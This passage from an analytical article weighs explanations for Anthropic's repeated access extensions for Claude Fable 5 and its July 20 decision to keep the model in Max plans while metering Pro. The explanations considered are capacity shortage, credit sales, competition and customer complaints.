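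Publicity was probably not Anthropic's main reason for the extensions. It announced the second on a Sunday, when a busier day would probably have drawn more attention, and it apparently did not email subscribers about the first. Each extension did produce a new round of articles, but the coverage was partly about how annoying the deadlines were, and some of it recommended a competitor.

The suspicion about credits, which dates from the launch, is more plausible. Each extension gave people more time to build the model into their work. The $100 credit also led Pro subscribers to set up usage credits and a payment method, and some of them would presumably keep paying once the credit ran out.

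On the other hand, each extension delayed the date when subscribers had to start buying credits. On July 20, Anthropic included the model in Max, giving up most of the credit income from its keenest users. If it had wanted to sell as many credits as possible, it should have charged those users, because they were the most likely to pay.

Stronger evidence would be internal messages showing that Anthropic had decided on an extension before it announced the previous cutoff, usage records showing plenty of spare capacity in early July, or a sales target for credits tied to the deadlines. No such evidence is publicly known. HotHardware noted in May that Anthropic was heading towards a stock market listing and needed investors to believe in its value. That gives the company a motive to attract attention and raise revenue, but most companies have those motives.

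Anthropic could also have welcomed the attention without planning it. That possibility is compatible with any other explanation, so it explains very little about why the date kept moving.

### Why Max kept the model and Pro lost it

The July 20 terms are more useful for comparing the explanations, because Anthropic had to choose which plans would still include Fable 5. It kept the model in the $100 and $200 plans and charged subscribers on the $20 plan for usage.

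*Claude Fable 5 access changes from July 20* (Jha, 2026) linked the change to the cost of heavy users. That cost is a good reason to meter usage, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic metered Pro. Max subscribers have much larger allowances, so each can cost the company more, and Anthropic would have started with them if it had wanted to prevent the largest individual losses.

The choice makes more sense if computing power was scarce and Anthropic wanted to earn the most revenue from it. If the ratios in its 2025 estimates of weekly hours still held in July 2026, subscribers on the $100 plan paid about 43% more per unit of allowance than Pro subscribers, and those on the $200 plan paid about 67% more.

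That calculation assumes everyone uses the same share of their allowance. Max subscribers probably use more of theirs, which would reduce or even reverse the advantage. But Anthropic also lost more revenue when one of them left, since a $200 subscription brings in as much as ten Pro subscriptions. People who pay that much are also likely to care which plan includes the best model.

Anthropic kept the 50% cap for Max, which suggests that it was worried about losing those customers. If a shortage of computing power had been its only concern, it could have kept its original plan and charged everyone for Fable 5, which would have saved more computing power than charging only Pro. It could also have lowered the cap to 25% on every plan.

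Competition alone is also a poor explanation. OpenAI was offering Sol to people who paid $20 a month, so a company concerned only with matching OpenAI would have kept Fable 5 in Pro, Anthropic's cheapest plan. Dropping it from Pro makes sense if Anthropic could not afford to serve everyone and chose to protect the subscriptions that brought in the most money.

Complaints explain the division between plans even less well. Pro subscribers had been waiting for permanent access since June, just like Max subscribers, and there is no sign that they minded losing it less. If Anthropic had only wanted to stop the complaints, it would have kept the model in every plan, perhaps with a smaller share for Pro. The $100 credit may have been a response to Pro subscribers' frustration, but it also limited what Anthropic would spend on them.

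Anthropic may have listened mainly to complaints from Max subscribers, who were probably among the heaviest and most vocal users. If so, it was giving more weight to people who paid more, which is much the same explanation as fear of losing its most valuable customers.

Most likely, a capacity shortage led Anthropic to make access temporary, cap it and finally take it away from Pro, while competition kept it from letting the cutoff take effect for Max after Sol came out. Complaints could have contributed by showing Anthropic which customers might leave. The July 7 extension is the least certain case, since capacity alone could have been the reason for it.

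A claim that Anthropic invented the shortage would be much harder to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. The company was paying SpaceX well above the usual price and seeking more capacity from Meta, which would be an expensive way to support a marketing story about a subscription feature.

Anthropic's later behaviour leaves some doubt about the capacity explanation. Jha noted on July 19 that the company had not said whether more capacity would change the new limits, and in early December Pro subscribers still had to pay extra for Fable models. Demand may have grown as fast as the supply of chips. But Anthropic may also have found that Fable models give people a reason to buy a more expensive plan, and could keep the models out of Pro even after the shortage ends.
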